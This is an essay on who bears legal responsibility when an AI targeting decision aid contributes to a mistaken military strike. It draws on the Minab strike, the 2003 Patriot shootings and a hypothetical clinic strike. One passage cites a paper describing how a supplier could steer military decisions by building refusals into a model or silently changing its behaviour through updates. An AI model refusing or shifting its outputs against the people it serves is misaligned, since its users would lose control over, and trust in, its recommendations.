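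Decision aids make it less clear what commanders must verify. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders must check the reliability of the aid as well as the target. Marta Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), arguing that failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data would itself breach that duty. No court has adopted either view in the cases Gbele and Bo discuss, but both views have some older support. A report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, written for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia, said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. An aid that sorts intelligence is now part of that system.

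A strike that stays within a limit on civilian deaths must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If orders allow up to five civilian deaths, a strike that will probably kill two might be lawful against a rocket launcher about to fire but unlawful against an empty truck.

### War crimes and honest mistakes

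A war crime requires a serious violation of the laws of war and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. According to Just Security, even gross negligence does not meet this standard. An officer who sincerely mistakes a clinic for a warehouse has not intended to attack a clinic.

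Lawyers disagree about whether someone who attacks civilians recklessly, meaning that they knowingly take a high and unjustified risk, acts willfully. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that they do. More than 100 experts based in the United States said in April 2026 that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. But Kumar explains that the American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

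The disagreement matters for decision aids because someone who clicks past a warning about old data has knowingly taken a risk without wanting any civilian to die. That person has probably not committed a war crime on the American view but may have on the tribunal's. Bo adds that a gross failure to verify a target can also be evidence of intent or recklessness, so the duty to take precautions matters in a criminal trial even though breaching it is not automatically a crime.

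American prosecutors face a further difficulty because military law has no specific list of war crimes. They would have to charge ordinary offenses such as murder or manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, compares this to forcing a square peg through a round hole.

### When a superior is criminally liable

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. The Rome Statute sets three main tests for a military commander:

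- **Control.** The commander had effective command or authority over the people who committed the crimes.
- **Knowledge.** The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
- **Failure to act.** The commander did not take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution.

Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Military commanders face a stricter test, but Just Security gives only the civilian test when it discusses commanders' liability for Minab.

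A live map or video feed could help prove that a commander controlled the troops and knew what they were doing. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander of troops in another country. A general who can watch a company and call its captain would find it harder to use that defense.

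The doctrine of command responsibility depends on a subordinate committing a crime. If a captain made an honest mistake, the general had no crime to prevent or punish. Software doesn't count as such a subordinate because it can't commit a crime. A general who lets unreliable software choose targets may have violated a separate duty to take precautions, but the personal consequences are much weaker.

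### Military discipline and state responsibility

Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal law, a service member commits dereliction by willfully or negligently failing to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to hit civilians. Just Security therefore calls Article 92 the most realistic route to a conviction over Minab, if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. The article applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst could not be charged under it.

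Commanders can also reprimand officers or remove them from their posts without a trial. General McChrystal reprimanded officers after Uruzgan, but Kumar finds that the Pentagon disciplined people after only a few mistaken strikes. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the penalties were minimal.

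A state answers for what its armed forces do, including what they do on a supplier's advice, whether or not any individual is found guilty. If a strike violates the law of war, the state owes full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The United States often makes *ex gratia* payments instead of reparation, compensating families without admitting wrongdoing.

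These rules are hard to enforce against a powerful state. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew used the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A US appeals court ruled in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, that the victims' families could sue neither the government nor the companies that had built Aegis. In 1996 the United States settled with Iran and agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

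### What US policy requires of human judgment

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. The standard doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that a person can meet it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

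Whether the directive covers a decision aid depends on where the aid sits. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which probably leaves out a program like Maven that advises a staff. But it covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out potential targets to an operator or rank targets the operator has selected. The same algorithm could therefore fall under the directive inside a missile launcher and outside it on a captain's tablet. (The tablet in the opening example is a borderline case, since one tap sends the fire order to a battery.)

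For weapons, the directive requires realistic testing against an adapting enemy, trained operators, data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and an interface that trained operators readily understand. A captain who has four minutes to judge a recommendation needs all of this just as much, but the exclusion means the directive does not require it for decision aids.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The memorandum says commanders remain accountable "at every level of command", but that sentence concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision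 aids' recommendations (Gallego (2026)). He at least recognizes that an aid can cause friendly-fire deaths without being a weapon.

Congress may settle part of this question in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's June draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.

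The House draft is vaguer overall but more useful on accountability. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that it would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force, even when the systems involved are only "artificial intelligence-enabled". That wording could cover decision aids, but it doesn't mention the person who sets a threshold.

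### What other states say about human control

America's allies use similar phrases, which are compared in an article about commanders who approve AI-recommended strikes on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles, revised in 2024, require "clear human responsibility". At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, issued a joint statement calling for "meaningful human control". The talks are about weapons, so even this phrase, the strongest of the three, doesn't clearly apply to a program that only advises.

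The different wordings matter most in a coalition. In an imagined scene in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use and proportionate controls, but it sets no standard for that decision. The allies all accept the same basic law on distinguishing civilians, proportionality and precautions, but they differ over procedures, training and record-keeping, which would determine what the commander could check in 90 seconds.

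### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot air-defense batteries killed three allied airmen in two incidents during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot's computer classifies objects its radar detects and shows the crew which ones to engage. It can also fire in automatic mode.

On March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them, so they fired, killing both men on board the jet.

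Britain's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, accepted that the crew had fired in self-defense. It found several causes further back:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
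- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), the officer who ordered the launchers made ready meant only to prepare for an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the order was enough to make it fire.

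The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated mostly automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. No punishment of either crew became public.

In the Tornado case, the crew had formal authority to fire, but whoever had chosen the criteria held much of the real authority. The two inquiries were more careful than most and recognized this. They explained the deaths well and did not simply blame the crews, but they did not publicly hold anyone responsible for choosing the criteria, the decision that had contributed most to the first of those deaths.

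### A captain, a general, an analyst and a supplier

Suppose the truck from the opening example is parked beside a building that the Army's database lists as a disused warehouse. The building is now a clinic, and the truck is delivering medicine. The aid labels the truck a rocket launcher with 85 percent confidence. Because of the outdated entry, it also predicts no civilian deaths.

The general has authorized captains to approve any strike with at least 85 percent confidence and no expected civilian deaths. A civilian analyst should have rechecked the entry two years ago but had thousands of others to check. The supplier's software shows the entry's date only on a second screen, which the captain doesn't open. The captain approves the strike with two minutes left, and it kills nine people.

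| | Duty to take precautions | War crime | Command responsibility | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Perhaps met, given the short time | No, if the mistake was honest | No, since no subordinate committed a crime | Possible, if the captain neglected a known check |
| General | Probably breached, if nobody tested the data behind the order | Only with intent or, on the broader view, recklessness | No, since the captain committed no crime | Possible, if the general had a clear duty to test it |
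| Analyst | Unclear, since the analyst neither planned nor decided on the attack | No | No, since the analyst commands nobody | Not under military law, though an employer could act |
| Supplier | Not directly bound | Very unlikely without knowledge of the danger | No, since the supplier has no command | Not under military law, though the contract may allow penalties |

The state probably violated the law and owes reparation. On these facts, though, quite possibly no individual would face a criminal charge.

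Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the captain had opened the second screen, seen a four-year-old date and ignored a platoon that could have looked at the building, a dereliction charge would become realistic. If a staff officer had told the general that a third of the database was wrong, and the general had left the order unchanged, a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for a war crime might consider that charge. If the analyst had been a sergeant with a written deadline, Article 92 could apply to the analyst as well.

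The sergeant's case points to a bias in the rules. Dereliction requires a specific duty, and junior people have far more specific duties than generals do. A sergeant's failure to recheck an entry by Friday is much easier to prove than a general's failure to exercise sound judgment, even though the general had far more control over how the Army used the data.

By setting the threshold at 85 percent, the general accepted a risk of error in advance. If the aid's scores are accurate, about three of every 20 objects it marks at exactly 85 percent are not launchers, though some of the three may be other military vehicles. A captain who approves a strike on one of these objects can reasonably hope that it is a launcher, but a general whose captains approve 200 such strikes should expect about 30 mistakes. The general therefore knows more about the overall risk than anyone who approves a strike.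 A prosecutor could argue that accepting this risk was reckless if the general knew that many of the mistakes would kill civilians, but the argument is largely untested, and all military orders carry some risk of error.

The supplier is the hardest to hold liable. Its decision to hide the date may have contributed as much to the deaths as anything the captain did. But the Army accepted the design, and *Koohi* suggests that American courts would probably dismiss the families' claims. If the supplier had concealed a known fault, the government would have a much better claim against it than the victims would.

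### Blame on the captain, or on nobody

The captain risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may blame an accident on a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish drew on civilian cases, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

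The captain fits the description well. The strike carries the name of the captain, who is in uniform and subject to military law, and the time of approval. Officials who want to keep using the aid could say that it only made a recommendation and that a trained officer chose to follow it. Both statements would be true but would leave out the order, the old entry and the hidden date.

Military cases give mixed support to the prediction that juniors will take the blame. The Patriot inquiries largely excused the crews, and the heavier reprimands after Uruzgan went to more senior officers. It may be more common for nobody to be held to account, at least for large strikes involving many people.

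Philosophers call such a result a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that neither the maker nor the user can fairly be held responsible for behavior that neither could predict or control. In the clinic strike, though, the aid's recommendation was predictable to anyone who knew the building's entry was wrong. The gap arose because the knowledge, the power and the duty to act belonged to different people, each of whom made a fairly ordinary mistake, so explaining the algorithm better would not close it.

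### Whether existing law is enough

One reply is that the law already covers this because commanders choose to use the aid, and they answer for that choice just as an officer answers for relying on an unreliable scout. Just Security similarly argues that nobody can delegate the legal duty of verification to an algorithm. The duty to do everything feasible also adapts to new tools without a change in wording. If software can easily compare a target with last week's satellite image, a commander who has that software will find it harder to justify not using it.

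This argument is persuasive when applied to the general, who decided that captains would use the aid and on what terms. It is weaker for the captain, who approved this strike but did not choose to depend on the aid. The Army issued the tablet, the division ordered its use, and a captain who checked everything by hand would miss most of the targets.

A gap in criminal law is sometimes justified. If every honest mistake could lead to prison, officers might refuse to approve strikes that would save their own soldiers or other civilians. Most legal systems reserve serious criminal charges for people who meant harm or knowingly risked it. That reasoning justifies not prosecuting the captain, but it doesn't excuse the general, the Army and the supplier from explaining why the screen showed a clinic as a warehouse.

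Existing law therefore seems adequate for establishing that the state did wrong, but poor at holding the right individuals responsible. Article 92 can already be used to punish neglect, so the Army would close much of this gap by giving senior people and their staffs duties as specific as the sergeant's. That is probably a better remedy than creating new crimes.

### Logs of advice and refusals

A log can show what the aid recommended, what the captain saw and how long the captain took to decide. Bo suggests tamper-resistant records for this purpose, and the Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind a target. The Cove proposes a spoken version, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data. The commander repeats each item before deciding.

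Such records could make the crumple zone worse if they cover only the last step. A log containing only "captain approved, 02:47" is strong evidence against the captain and no one else. It should also record who last changed the threshold, how old the data was, which warnings were dismissed, and which superiors had the target on their screens.

The Army needs to log refusals in the same way. If it records only approvals, nobody will learn how often captains were right to refuse. If superiors use the log to find captains who refuse too often, captains will soon stop refusing.

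The state also has to own the records. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how a supplier with no command authority can influence military decisions by building refusals into a model, changing its behavior in an update, or withholding the information that would explain an output. They propose that the state hold the logs, thresholds and approval steps in its own software and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests, but the proposal would at least let investigators find out which version of a model the captain had used.

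### Named owners for thresholds

Every threshold could list the officer who approved it, the reason, the expected error rate and an expiry date. The general in the example would then have to sign a statement that about three in 20 recommendations at the limit would be wrong. Some generals would choose a higher threshold after seeing this. The signature would also create the kind of specific duty that Article 92 requires, because an officer who signed and then ignored reports of a higher error rate than expected would have neglected a known duty.

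Someone also needs to be responsible for the data, with the power to withdraw entries that nobody has checked in time. An analyst who is responsible for thousands of entries but has no staff and no power to suspend entries would only become another person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Responsibility for a decision aid should extend to its updates. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, and The Cove raises the question of whether decision aids need a fresh review whenever someone retrains or replaces the model. A general who approved a score of 85 percent for one version has not really approved it for the next, because the same score may mean something different.

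### Time to refuse

A right to refuse is of little help to a captain who has no time to use it. In The Cove's scene, the legal officer has 30 of the 90 seconds. One of the article's remedies is a script of five questions for that officer, including what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. The officer would have six seconds for each question and its answer.

A better rule would set the minimum time according to the target, so that a strike on a building rarely has a short deadline. When time runs out, the aid should cancel the recommendation instead of passing it on as approved. Canceling would sometimes let a real launcher escape and fire on the captain's soldiers, so the general should decide openly which kinds of target justify the greater risk of a hasty approval.

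The Cove also suggests a second approver for strikes above a set level of risk. This can catch a careless decision, but it takes time, and if the second approver is always a superior, it moves authority up the chain of command. It also fails when both people look at the same bad data, so the second approver should have to consult a different source, such as a recent image or the nearest platoon. Another captain could do this just as well as a superior.

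### Reviews that follow real authority

An inquiry that starts with the person who approved a strike tends to stay focused on that person. Investigators could instead work backward from the recommendation and ask who chose the data, who set the limits, who decided how much time the captain had, and who could have intervened. The clinic inquiry would then include the general and the supplier from the first day.

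A general who set a threshold in an AI decision aid should not appoint or supervise an inquiry into it, so the appointing officer should outrank everyone responsible for a relevant setting and have had no part in the operation. Contracts should require suppliers to give investigators access to their engineers and test results. Civilian agencies that maintain target data would need similar obligations, because their staff are not subject to military discipline.

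Near misses should get the same reviews. A captain who notices the clinic and refuses has found the same faulty entry without anyone dying, and has no reason to hide it. The Senate draft's repository would collect such cases, at least for the systems it covers. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the test office that the draft relies on to check whether systems work in realistic conditions. Few people would then have time to investigate the warnings in the repository.
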